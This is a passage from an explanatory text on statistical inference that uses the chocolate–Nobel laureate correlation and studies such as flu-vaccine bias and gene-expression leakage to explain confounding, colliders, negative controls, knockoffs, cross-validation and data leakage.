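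When chocolate is controlled for instead, the published correlation between GDP and laureates is only 0.20 (p = 0.37). Chocolate consumption may be a better indicator of long-standing prosperity than one year's GDP is, which is a more plausible explanation than that chocolate matters and wealth doesn't.

Adjustment also doesn't remove the effects of confounders missing from the data, unless they overlap with the ones included. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) suggests that the education systems of developed countries could explain the correlation in the chocolate graph. To produce the remaining partial correlation of 0.60, a single unmeasured confounder would need a correlation of about 0.77 with both chocolate and laureates among countries of equal GDP. For a remaining correlation of 0.40, about 0.63 would be enough. Several weaker confounders could also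 produce these correlations together.

Twenty-three countries are too few to control for many confounders at once. A regression with chocolate and 21 controls would fit the data perfectly even if every control were random noise. Even with far fewer controls, the estimated chocolate slope can become imprecise if the controls are correlated with chocolate consumption. In the Japanese notes, adding GDP raises the slope's standard error from 0.60 to 0.76, even though the model fits better. If the controls predicted 90% of the variation in chocolate consumption, the standard error could roughly triple.

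The estimate then depends on the few countries that don't fit the pattern of richer countries eating more chocolate, so one or two of them can decide the result. Japan is fairly rich but eats little chocolate, and it has few laureates per head, which fits Messerli's hypothesis. Poland is much poorer, eats almost five times as much chocolate and also has few laureates, which counts against it.

A long list of possible controls also leaves more room for a hidden search, since ten optional controls can be combined in 1,024 ways.

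### Controls that create a correlation

Some controls make results less accurate. For example, controlling for a collider, a variable that two others both affect, can create a correlation between those two where there was none.

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* illustrates this with Hollywood actors. In its model, talent and friendliness are unrelated, and each of them makes an actor more successful. Talent and friendliness both have a correlation of 0.58 with success and a correlation of zero with each other. Controlling for success gives

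partial r = (0 − 0.58 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.58²) = −0.5

Among equally successful actors, the unfriendly ones tend to be more talented, since something else must have made up for their unfriendliness. This negative correlation between friendliness and talent helps predict how talented a rude film star is, but making actors ruder wouldn't improve their acting.

Restricting the data can have the same effect as adding a control. If we looked only at successful actors, talent and friendliness would again be negatively correlated. Suppose chocolate and Nobel Prizes both improve a country's reputation abroad. A graph of only the countries with strong reputations could then show a negative correlation between chocolate and prizes, even if the two were unrelated across all countries.

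A study of births in the United States in 1991 found that smokers' babies were more likely to have a low birth weight and more likely to die. Among babies with a low birth weight, however, smokers' babies were *less* likely to die. A likely explanation is that low birth weight has other causes, some of them more dangerous than smoking. Smoking is often the reason a smoker's baby is small, so one of the more dangerous causes is more likely to be responsible when a non-smoker's baby is small.

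In the textbook's model of this example, smoking adds 2 points to a baby's risk score, one directly and one through low birth weight. If the other causes of low birth weight add 4 points directly, a regression that controls for birth weight estimates smoking's effect as −1 instead of 2, as if smoking protected babies.

### Controls that remove a real effect

Birth weight in this example is also a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Controlling for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it, so it is a mistake to control for birth weight if we want to know whether smoking is harmful overall. We can control for it to learn what smoking does apart from lowering birth weight, as long as nothing else affects both birth weight and survival.

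The publication count that Doi and colleagues used may be a mediator too. If flavanols made scientists think more clearly, the scientists would presumably write more or better papers, and those papers would win the prizes. Comparing countries with the same number of papers would hide much of that effect. Research funding and talent could affect both papers and prizes, which would make the number of papers a collider as well.

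Controlling for papers could also remove some of the confounding by wealth that GDP misses, because wealth probably leads to prizes mainly by paying for research. This is an advantage if chocolate has no effect on research. But whether it does is the question under dispute, and a weaker correlation after controlling for papers can't answer it, because the correlation could weaken either way.

Even GDP could be partly a mediator. If chocolate improved a whole population's thinking, it might raise productivity as well as the number of prizes. Adjusting for GDP would then remove some of chocolate's real effect. This seems far less likely than wealth leading people to buy more chocolate, but we can't rule it out from the correlations alone.

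### Choosing the controls

A causal diagram makes these assumptions explicit by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the chocolate graph, a simple version would have these arrows:

- wealth → chocolate
- wealth → research spending → papers → prizes
- regional history → chocolate
- regional history → universities → papers → prizes
- chocolate → clearer thinking → papers → prizes
- chocolate → national reputation ← prizes

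The fifth line is Messerli's hypothesis. To test it, we have to keep that path open and block the other paths between chocolate and prizes. Two of those begin with an arrow pointing *into* chocolate, and *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* calls these backdoor paths. One goes from chocolate back to wealth, then through research spending to prizes. The other goes back to regional history, then through universities to prizes.

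Controlling for wealth blocks the first backdoor path, and controlling for either regional history or universities blocks the second. Controlling for papers would block both, but it would also block Messerli's path. The route through national reputation is already blocked because two arrows meet there, and controlling for reputation would open it.

A workable rule is to control for factors that came before the exposure (here, eating chocolate) and plausibly affect both it and the outcome, and to leave out anything that the exposure or outcome could have affected. The analyst should choose these controls before seeing how they change the result. For the chocolate graph, the controls would be region and the wealth and education in the decades before each prize, but not papers or reputation. The analysis would also need chocolate figures from before the prizes, which Messerli didn't have.

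The rule works only if the diagram is correct, and different arrows may require different controls. If wealthier countries eat more chocolate only because they are colder, climate belongs in the diagram too, and Roberts and Winters were right to include temperature. If temperature affects chocolate consumption but has no other connection with prizes, controlling for it removes no bias and makes the estimate less precise.

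## Comparing with variables that should show no effect

An analyst can use a negative control to detect the influence of a confounder even when it is missing from the data. The analyst repeats the analysis with two variables that can't affect each other. If a link still appears, something other than cause and effect produced it, and may also have produced the original result.

The idea comes from laboratories, where researchers repeat an experiment without the active ingredient and check that nothing happens. Outside the laboratory, the control must have no causal link with the variable it is paired with and must share the biases that could distort the original result, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). A control exposure replaces the suspected cause, and a control outcome replaces the suspected effect. Economists and political scientists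 run similar checks called placebo tests, although *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that they don't agree on a definition.

Noise variables, which are columns of random numbers, meet only the first condition. They have no connection with wealth, geography or anything else, so they can expose chance correlations but not confounding.

### Flu vaccines before the flu season

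Many studies had found that older people who get a flu vaccine are much less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2005) checked this finding with a control outcome, deaths before the flu season, which a flu vaccine can't prevent. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. The table shows the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, so 1 means no difference.

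| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before flu was circulating. The vaccine couldn't have caused this difference, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated. The gap probably narrows over time because many of the people who were too ill to get vaccinated die within a few months.

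Adjusting for the illnesses in people's medical records moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. One possible reason is that people who frequently see a doctor get both diagnoses and vaccinations, while some of the frailest people get neither. Without the figures from before the flu season, the adjusted result would have looked like even better evidence that the vaccine worked.

If the bias faded steadily, the figure for deaths during the flu season would be about 0.54 even if the vaccine had no benefit, and the actual figure was 0.56. This doesn't show that the vaccine is useless, because flu causes only a small share of winter deaths, and even a vaccine that prevented many flu deaths would barely change the total.

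### Tea, wine, IKEA and serial killers

Several researchers have run such checks on the chocolate graph. Some tested links that should exist if flavanols help countries win Nobel Prizes, and others tested links that should not exist. The first, second and last rows of the table come from Maurage and colleagues, and the rest from Roberts and Winters.

| Pair of variables | r | Countries | Expected if flavanols win prizes? |
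|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and laureates | 0.03 | 23 | Yes |
| Wine and laureates | 0.16 | 23 | Yes |
| Chocolate and average IQ | 0.27 | 23 | Yes |
| Chocolate and serial and rampage killers | 0.52 | 18 | No |
| Road deaths and laureates | −0.55 | 23 | No |
| IKEA stores and laureates | 0.82 | 23 | No |

The three correlations that the flavanol hypothesis predicts are the three weakest.

Tea and wine are both rich in flavanols, so their correlations with Nobel Prizes are a test of Messerli's proposed mechanism. The 95% confidence interval is −0.39 to 0.44 for tea and −0.27 to 0.54 for wine. Modest correlations are therefore still possible, but both intervals lie entirely below chocolate's, which starts at 0.56. This is evidence against the idea that a country's total flavanol intake drives its prizes, though it doesn't rule out an effect from something else in chocolate. Confounding could also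 hide a real benefit of wine, since people in Portugal and Italy drink a lot of it and those countries may have few laureates for other reasons. Maurage and colleagues say in their summary that the tea and wine figures disprove Messerli's interpretation, but in the main text they say only that flavanols don't "fully explain" the correlation, which fits the figures better.

The wine result also depends on the choice of countries. Baggio's *Food consumption, cognitive functions and Nobel laureates* correlated laureates per head with 20 foods and drinks, using around 60 countries for most of them, judging by its p-values. Tea still showed almost no correlation (r = −0.08), but wine had a correlation of 0.58. Many of the additional countries are probably poorer, drink little wine and have few laureates per head. Tea is therefore better evidence than wine against the flavanol explanation.

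IKEA stores are a control exposure because they shouldn't affect how many Nobel Prizes a country wins. Their correlation of 0.82 with Nobel laureates shows that a non-causal association in these countries can be as strong as chocolate's. That undermines any argument that chocolate must have an effect because its correlation is so strong. It doesn't show that chocolate has no effect, or that the two correlations have the same source. The IKEA correlation may partly reflect the company's many stores in the Nordic countries, which also have many laureates, and the fact that both figures are per head. Maurage and colleagues don't report how many other unlikely variables they tried. Someone who searches for an absurd correlation will tend to find one with unusually strong confounding, so it is better to choose control variables before looking at their correlations.

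Baggio's list of 20 foods is useful because it includes those without a significant correlation with Nobel laureates. With ordinary correlation coefficients, 8 of the foods had a p-value below 0.05. With rank correlations, 16 did, including apples, potatoes and eggs. Significant correlations between foods and Nobel laureates are therefore common, so chocolate's correlation means little unless it stands out from the others.

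Roberts and Winters used serial and rampage killers as a control outcome, assuming that chocolate doesn't cause murders. They took the number of known killers since 1900 from Wikipedia, divided it by population and used the logarithm. Its correlation with chocolate consumption suggests that consumption tracks something else about a country, such as its wealth or how well it documents its crimes. This is weak evidence by itself, because the correlation's confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.79 even before allowing for the similarity of neighbouring countries.

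The IQ correlation is a more direct test of Messerli's hypothesis than the others, because he used laureates only as a proxy for a population's cognitive function. But estimates of national IQ are unreliable, and the confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.61 includes fairly strong correlations.

### Ranking a link against thousands of others

One absurd correlation shows that two variables can be strongly correlated without one causing the other, but not how often this happens. To find out, an analyst can calculate thousands of correlations between real variables of the same kind and see where the correlation being tested ranks among them.

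The linguists Dan Dediu and Robert Ladd tested a link between genes and tonal languages this way. Two genes involved in brain growth, *ASPM* and *Microcephalin*, each have a relatively new variant that is common in some parts of the world and rare in others. Dediu and Ladd found that both variants are rarer in populations that speak tonal languages (*Linguistic tone is related to the population frequency of the adaptive haplogroups*, 2007). Across 49 populations, the correlations were −0.53 and −0.54, with p-values of about 0.0001.

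They then correlated each of 983 gene variants with each of 26 features of language, such as word order, which gave 25,558 correlations. Their two original correlations were stronger than 98.5% of these, but about 380 pairs had correlations at least as strong. If the 49 populations were independent and genes had nothing to do with language, we would expect only two or three pairs with correlations that strong.

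The usual p-value is far too small because the correlations vary more than they would if the populations were independent. Their standard deviation was 0.218. For unrelated variables in n independent populations, it should be 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.144 for the 49 populations here. A standard deviation of 0.218 corresponds to only 22 independent populations. Ranking automatically allows for this dependence, known as Galton's problem, because the other genes and language features also spread through migration and shared ancestry. It gives a p-value of about 0.015 instead of about 0.0001.

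Roberts and Winters recommend this approach, arguing that researchers should compare a hypothesis with rival explanations instead of with random chance. But the result depends on a fair comparison group. Nearly all the other variants were short repeated stretches of DNA, whereas the variants of *ASPM* and *Microcephalin* had attracted attention partly because of their striking geographic pattern. If ordinary variants follow geography less closely, the variants of these two genes could show a stronger correlation even if they have no effect.

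Dediu explains in *Tone and genes* (2021) that the hypothesis came from noticing that maps of the two variants resembled a map of tonal languages. He and Ladd then tested it on data that included those same maps. A rank in the top 1.5% is less impressive for a pair found through this hidden search, because it was picked for seeming to match.

Later evidence supported the link with *ASPM* but not the one with *Microcephalin*. *ASPM-lexical tone association in speakers of a tone language* reports a test of how well 426 Cantonese speakers could tell tones apart. According to Dediu, performance was associated with *ASPM* in the predicted direction, even after adjusting for musical training and non-verbal intelligence, but not with *Microcephalin*. An earlier experiment with 32 American English speakers also found an effect only for *ASPM*, though apparently in the opposite direction, which Dediu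 attributes to the task. When he repeated the population study with 175 samples, a weak link with *ASPM* remained, while the one with *Microcephalin* looked like a false positive caused by differences between Africa and the rest of the world. The two genes had been almost tied in the original ranking, so a high rank was a good reason to run an experiment but couldn't show which link was causal.

Medical researchers use a similar method to correct p-values. They analyse dozens of drugs that don't cause the illness in question and measure how far the results stray from zero. Bots and colleagues describe how this gives a realistic benchmark for the drug under study. The calculation is roughly

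z = (estimate − average of the controls) / √(spread of the controls² + standard error²)

Suppose a drug appears to raise the risk of an illness by 50%. On a logarithmic scale this is 0.405, and with a standard error of 0.1 the p-value is about 0.00005. Now suppose that drugs known not to cause the illness appear to raise its risk by 10% on average, or 0.095 on the same scale, and that this bias varies between drugs with a standard deviation of 0.2, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the average bias leaves 0.31, and combining the standard error with the variation in bias gives a new standard error of 0.224. The estimate is then only 1.39 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is 0.17. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and it works only if the estimates for the comparison drugs suffer from the same biases as the estimate for the drug under study.

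To apply ranking to the chocolate graph, someone could collect a few hundred national statistics for the same 23 countries, without checking whether they correlate with laureates, and count how many have a correlation above chocolate's 0.791. IKEA stores are already known to correlate with laureates more strongly than chocolate does.

### Noise variables and knockoffs

Noise variables help an analyst choose which of many possible predictors to keep. If a method ranks a column of random numbers above national income, its ranking of the other variables is not very reliable either.

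Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, turned this into a procedure. Their software, Boruta, adds a shuffled copy of every variable to the data, then measures how much each column helps to predict the outcome. The best score among the shuffled copies becomes the threshold for the real variables, as *Development of a diagnostic predictive model for determining child stunting in Malawi* explains. Boruta reshuffles many times and counts how often each real variable passes. A variable with an even chance of passing each round would pass at least 15 out of 20 rounds only about 2% of the time.

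Shuffling is less suitable for data on countries. *Country-level factors dynamics and ABO/Rh blood groups contribution to COVID-19 mortality* used Boruta on national data. Neighbouring countries have similar statistics, and shuffling removes that similarity, so a real variable can score higher than its shuffled copies just because it varies with geography. The permutation tests on random walks failed for much the same reason.

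Shuffled copies also mislead when the real variables correlate with each other. Suppose that wealth predicts the number of laureates and that car ownership adds nothing once wealth is known. Car ownership will still correlate with the number of laureates, because rich countries have more cars. Its shuffled copy won't, so car ownership will look useful by comparison.

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, solve this with a better kind of fake variable, called a knockoff. Without using the laureate figures, the analyst constructs a knockoff of car ownership that has the same correlation with wealth, and with every other variable in the data, as real car ownership. If car ownership adds no information about the laureate figures beyond what the other variables provide, it and its knockoff are equally likely to show the stronger association with those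 figures.

Knockoffs let the analyst estimate the number of false discoveries. Suppose 40 real variables beat their knockoffs by a wide margin, and 4 knockoffs beat their real variables by the same margin. A useless variable is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so about 4 of the 40, or 10%, are probably useless. The analyst sets the margin to keep this share below a chosen limit.

Barber and Candès compared knockoffs with shuffled copies in a simulation with 300 data points and 100 moderately correlated variables, 30 of which affected the outcome. They aimed for at most 20% of discoveries to be false. The actual share was 12% with knockoffs and 46% with shuffled copies.

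Knockoffs are little help with the chocolate graph. The original method needs more data points than variables, so 23 countries would allow 22 variables at most. The strict version also adds one to the number of winning knockoffs when it estimates the share of false discoveries. Even if no knockoff wins, it has to select at least ten variables to keep that estimate at 10%, so it can't be used to judge a single claim.

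The method also doesn't test for causation. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) says it tests whether a variable helps predict the outcome once the other measured variables are known. Chocolate consumption could pass just because it indicates long-standing prosperity better than recent GDP does. The paper also notes that knockoffs are partly random, so two runs on the same data can select different variables.

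### What a negative control can miss

A negative control can only detect biases it shares with the original comparison. Finding no correlation between rainfall and Nobel laureates wouldn't make the chocolate graph more convincing, because a country's wealth doesn't affect its rainfall. Sweets without cocoa would be a much better control, because they contain no flavanols but, as with chocolate, richer countries can afford more of them. If these sweets correlated with laureates as strongly as chocolate does, wealth or something related to it would be a better explanation than flavanols.

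The data can't prove that a control shares the right biases, so researchers have to argue that it does, which they rarely do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which 43.5% didn't specify what type of bias the control was meant to detect and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

A control can also show no link because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel out. Conversely, *Negative controls* points out that a link in the control might come from a problem, such as measurement error, that doesn't affect the original result. For example, if the list of serial killers is more complete for some countries than others, that could create a correlation with chocolate without affecting the laureate figures.

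Even a well-chosen control that shows no link doesn't prove causation. Suppose countries celebrated their Nobel Prizes by eating chocolate, as Messerli suggested they might. Chocolate would then correlate with laureates and other sweets wouldn't, which is the same pattern we'd see if flavanols were the cause.

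## Holdout samples and cross-validation

Holdout samples and cross-validation check whether a pattern recurs in data that weren't used to find it. This makes them better suited to detecting chance correlations, whereas negative controls can reveal confounding.

### Holding data out

A holdout sample is data that the analyst sets aside before the analysis and uses only to test its result. The procedure has four steps:

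1. split the cases at random into two parts
2. explore the first part freely, choose the variables and fit a rule
3. write down the final rule and how to judge it
4. apply the rule to the second part once, without refitting it, and report the result.

The rule can be a regression equation or just a claim, such as "countries that eat more chocolate have more laureates". It will usually fit the first part better than the second, because fitting adapts it to chance patterns in the first part as well as to any real ones. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) advises against looking closely at the second part while exploring the data, since what analysts notice there can influence the rule without their realising it.

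The result depends on how the cases are split. The University of Michigan's *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap*, a set of course slides, compares straight and curved regression lines using 392 cars, half for fitting and half for testing. The estimated error changes noticeably from one random split to the next. It also tends to be slightly too high, because a line fitted to 196 cars usually predicts less accurately than one fitted to all 392.

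### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing, but never at the same time. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds. The analyst fits the rule on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing once. The average of the k test errors is an estimate of the rule's error on new cases.

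Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every case its own fold. The table applies it to the five invented countries from the start, where r was 0.9.

| Country | Actual laureates | Line fitted to all five | Line fitted to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| B | 9 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| C | 8 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| D | 17 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| E | 15 | 17.2 | 20.5 |

The prediction for each country is worse when the line is fitted without that country. The average squared error is 6.1 for the line fitted to all five countries and 18.8 for the leave-one-out predictions. Predicting each country's value as the average of the other four, without using chocolate, would give an error of 50. Using chocolate therefore reduces the squared error by 62%, compared with the 81% implied by r².

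Leave-one-out fits each rule on nearly all the data, so its estimate has little bias. But the fitted rules are almost identical, and the estimate can vary a lot from one dataset to another. With only two or three folds, each rule is fitted on much less data, which makes the estimated error too high. The University of Michigan slides recommend five or ten folds as a compromise. Analysts can also repeat the whole procedure with different random folds and average the results.

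### Nested cross-validation

Many methods have settings, such as how many variables to keep or how flexible a curve to allow. Analysts often try several settings and keep the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That error is too low, for the same reason that the strongest of many correlations is too strong. Suppose 100 useless rules are each used to predict the same 50 coin tosses. The best will typically get 34 right, or 68%.

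Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008) pointed out in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation* that faster computers had made it possible to test thousands or millions of variants this way.

Nested cross-validation solves this by putting one cross-validation inside another:

1. set one outer fold aside
2. divide the remaining data into inner folds, and use them to compare the settings
3. fit a rule with the best setting on all the data outside the outer fold
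4. test that rule on the outer fold
5. repeat for each outer fold and average the errors.

Five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings require fitting 505 rules. The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, so the result measures how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. Wang and Zou propose an "honest" form of leave-one-out for the same purpose and report that its estimates are nearly unbiased.

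### Large and small samples

With plenty of data, a single holdout is the simplest choice and the easiest to keep untouched until the final test. If a rule classifies 80% of held-out cases correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.8 with 10,000. Beyond a certain size, a larger holdout adds little precision.

With a few dozen cases, a holdout leaves too few for fitting and too few for testing, so cross-validation is usually better. *Analyzing Kernel Matrices for the Identification of Differentially Expressed Genes* notes that researchers strongly discourage holdouts for gene data, which typically contain few samples. Another option is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst fits the rule on the cases drawn and tests it on those left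 out. With 23 countries, each draw would leave out about eight.

Suppose Messerli had held out eight of his 23 countries. A correlation among eight countries has to reach 0.71 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.40, the correlation in the held-out countries would be positive and significant only about one time in six, and it would be below zero about one time in seven. A failed test on so few countries is therefore weak evidence that a correlation isn't real.

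If Messerli chose chocolate and laureates before seeing the figures, as his account suggests, he didn't need a holdout, because the full set of 23 countries was a fresh test of his hypothesis. Splitting it would have weakened the test. Holdouts and cross-validation matter when researchers used the data to help choose the variables or the rule.

### What happens to a fluke

Suppose someone sets eight countries aside and compares laureates with 25,155 noise variables in the other 15. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.87. But the winning variable is random, so its values in the eight held-out countries have nothing to do with the laureates there. Among those eight, the correlation has a 50% chance of keeping its sign and a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction.

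The size of the original search doesn't affect these chances, because the other variables in it were never compared with the held-out figures. This makes a holdout useful when nobody knows how many comparisons the analyst made. But if the analyst tests 40 noise variables on the holdout, one of them will pass on average, so the result still needs a correction for those 40 tests.

The table compares the winning noise variable with two real correlations of 0.79, one produced entirely by wealth and the other entirely by an effect of chocolate. It assumes that the countries are independent.

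| Result in eight held-out countries | Noise variable | Wealth produces the correlation | Chocolate produces the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Positive and significant | 2.5% | about 70% | about 70% |

The eight countries used for this test must be ones that didn't contribute to the original finding, so splitting Messerli's countries now won't work. We already know that r is 0.791 across all 23, so nearly any eight of them will show a positive correlation, even if the original result was a fluke.

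### Why a non-causal association passes

The last two columns of the table are identical because the test depends only on how strongly chocolate and laureates correlate, not on why they correlate.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can't rule out a confounder either. In the eight invented countries from the discussion of confounders, wealth produces the entire correlation of 0.8, and chocolate has no effect. Yet predicting each country's laureates from its chocolate consumption, using a line fitted to the other seven, reduces the squared error by 53% compared with predicting the average of those seven. Chocolate consumption predicts well here because it is correlated with wealth.

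The rule would fail if someone acted on it. If people in the four poorer countries each ate 4 kg more chocolate, the line fitted to all eight countries would predict 3.2 more laureates per 10 million people in each of the four. The actual number wouldn't change, because the countries would be no richer. The extra chocolate would break the link between chocolate and wealth that made the predictions work.

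Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait of an organism. Gene A affects the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. Since both genes predict the trait equally well, neither a holdout sample nor cross-validation could show which one affects it. Switching off gene A would weaken the trait, but switching off gene B would not change it. A laboratory test could therefore use either gene as a marker, but a drug would have to target gene A.

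Adding wealth to the rule for the chocolate graph would make the test more informative, but the result would have the same limitations as a partial correlation.

Passing a holdout test still makes chance a much less likely explanation. For some purposes, passing is all that matters, as when an insurer wants to predict which customers will make claims and doesn't need to know why they do.

### Choosing variables before making the folds

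Validation becomes unreliable when information from the test data influences the fitting, a problem called leakage. This commonly happens when researchers choose variables using all the data before dividing it into folds.

The University of Michigan slides illustrate this with 50 cases and 5,000 predictors, all of them noise. Each case belongs to one of two classes at random, so any rule should be wrong about half the time on new cases. The analyst picks the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the classes, cross-validates a rule that uses only those 100, and gets an estimated error of zero.

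Among 5,000 noise variables measured on 50 cases, the 100 strongest correlations with class, ignoring sign, will all be above about 0.33, and the strongest will be about 0.51. A simple rule can classify cases by adding up these 100 variables, after reversing the ones with negative correlations. The average score for each class is then about four standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes, so the rule almost never makes a mistake, even on cases in the held-out fold, because their classes helped to select the 100 variables.

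The remedy is to treat selection as part of the fitting and repeat it for every fold, using only the cases outside that fold. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* describes a similar simulation with 200 people and 1,000 made-up gene measurements. When selection was repeated for each fold, the estimated error was close to the correct 50%.

The same mistake could hide the fact that a correlate of Nobel laureates was found by searching many variables. If an analyst used all 23 countries to pick the best of 25,155 noise variables, then ran leave-one-out cross-validation on that variable alone, the variable would typically appear to cut the squared prediction error by about half, even though it is random.

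Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) showed the effect of this on real data in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. Other researchers had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue samples with few or no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two of the datasets. One had 2,000 genes measured in 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal), and the other had 7,129 genes measured in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia.

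Choosing genes from all the samples gave leave-one-out errors of 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data, using three genes each. Repeating the selection inside each of ten folds gave errors of about 15% and 5%. A holdout didn't help if its samples had already been used to choose the genes. An earlier analysis had chosen three genes from all the samples and then tested them on random subsets, which gave errors of 10.7% and zero.

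They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that the genes could carry no information about them. When they selected genes outside the folds, the error was still only about 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128. When they selected genes inside the folds, the error was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would give when 40 of the 62 samples are tumours.

The genes in the real data did carry information. Labelling every colon sample a tumour would be wrong 35% of the time, so an error of 15% is a considerable improvement. Leakage made this useful rule look nearly perfect, but it also made a worthless rule look useful, so the reported error alone doesn't show whether a rule is any good.

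Removing awkward cases can hide the problem. When Ambroise and McLachlan left out the six colon samples with doubtful labels, the gap between the two estimates almost disappeared. They warned that this was not reassuring, because any rule will look accurate once the hard-to-classify cases are removed.

Leakage can also distort comparisons between predictors. The University of Michigan slides discuss a breast cancer study that selected 70 of 4,918 genes by how strongly they correlated with the outcomes of 78 patients. In a regression on the same patients, a score based on those genes was associated with about 60 times the odds of the outcome and seemed far more informative than clinical measures such as tumour grade. The slides also include a second analysis, which splits the patients into 13 groups of six and predicts each group's outcomes with genes chosen from the other 72 patients. In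 that analysis, the gene score was associated with only about 5 times the odds, and its advantage over the clinical measures largely disappeared.

### Related cases on both sides of the split

A random split also fails if held-out cases are near copies of cases used for fitting. Suppose someone enters each of Messerli's 23 countries twice and runs ten-fold cross-validation on the 46 rows. About nine in ten held-out rows would have their duplicate in the data used for fitting. A rule that copied the laureate figure from the row with the most similar chocolate consumption would therefore look very accurate, even if the figures were random.

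Near copies are more common than exact ones. Several scans of the same patient, or neighbouring patches of one satellite image, resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the pattern under study, and so do countries. With the five groups of countries from the discussion of Galton's problem, an average of 7.7 of the eight countries in a random holdout would have a member of their own group among the other 15. If the Nordic countries happen to combine high chocolate consumption with many laureates for unrelated reasons, Norway and Denmark in the holdout will appear to confirm a pattern found using Sweden and Finland.

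The solution is to split the data by group, so that all of a patient's scans, or all the countries in a region, stay on the same side of the split. This usually makes the results look worse. It also leaves fewer independent units to test, which would be about five for Messerli's countries.

### Using the same holdout repeatedly

A holdout gradually loses its value if the analyst keeps reusing it. An analyst who tests a rule, dislikes the result, changes the rule and tests it again is fitting the rule to the holdout, even without looking at any individual case.

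Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured this with made-up data. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 noise variables and a random label, and held out half of the cases. Their imaginary analyst followed a seemingly careful procedure, keeping a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was stronger than 0.01 in each. From the variables she kept, she combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the non-holdout half into a rule, then tested it on the holdout.

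The rule was right for 63% of the held-out cases, although no rule could truly do better than 50%. About 500 of the 10,000 variables would pass the analyst's check by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, which is useless alone, but 500 together are enough to produce the 63%. The analyst used the holdout both to select variables and to test the rule, and cross-validation wouldn't have fixed this problem.

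Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that lets analysts reuse a holdout safely by limiting what they learn from it. The analyst never sees the held-out data, only the program's answers:

1. The analyst submits a rule.
2. The program compares the rule's accuracy on the fitting data with its accuracy on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, for instance within 4 percentage points, the program returns the accuracy on the *fitting* data. The analyst learns only that the rule has not overfitted by much.
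4. If they are further apart, the program returns the accuracy on the holdout, with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Together, these measures ensure that no single held-out case has much influence on the answers, so the analyst can't gradually adapt a rule to chance patterns in the holdout. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing information about individuals. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the rule's accuracy. When 20 of the variables really were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good rule.

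If the analyst chooses 100 rules one after another, however, the mathematical guarantee requires about 1.4 million held-out cases to keep every answer within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. About 415 would be enough if the analyst wrote down all 100 rules before using the holdout. The proof is cautious, and the experiment worked with 10,000 held-out cases and looser settings. Even so, the method suits large shared datasets and is no use for a dataset of 23 countries.

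*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that returns only a yes or no for each hypothesis. Whichever method researchers use, they must not have direct access to the holdout. If they can download it, as they can with most national statistics, they can test as many rules on it as they like.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are some of the larger reviews on it:

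| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with problems | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 | Improper predictors, later data used to predict earlier events, related cases |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 | Related cases on both sides |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 | No separate test data, joint preparation of fitting and test data |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 | Variables chosen with the test data |
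| Radiology | 50 | 39 | Several, including no separate test data |
| Genomics | 41 | 23 | Variables chosen with the test data |

Twenty of the reviews give both the number of papers examined and the number with problems. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Without the review of law papers, the figure is 48%. These percentages probably overstate how common leakage is in science as a whole, because a review that found nothing wrong wouldn't be on the list. But the total of 648 must be far too low, since most papers have never had such a review.

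An improper predictor is one that wouldn't be available when the prediction matters, or that partly contains the answer. For example, a rule that predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs will do very well in a holdout sample, but it only identifies people who have already been diagnosed.

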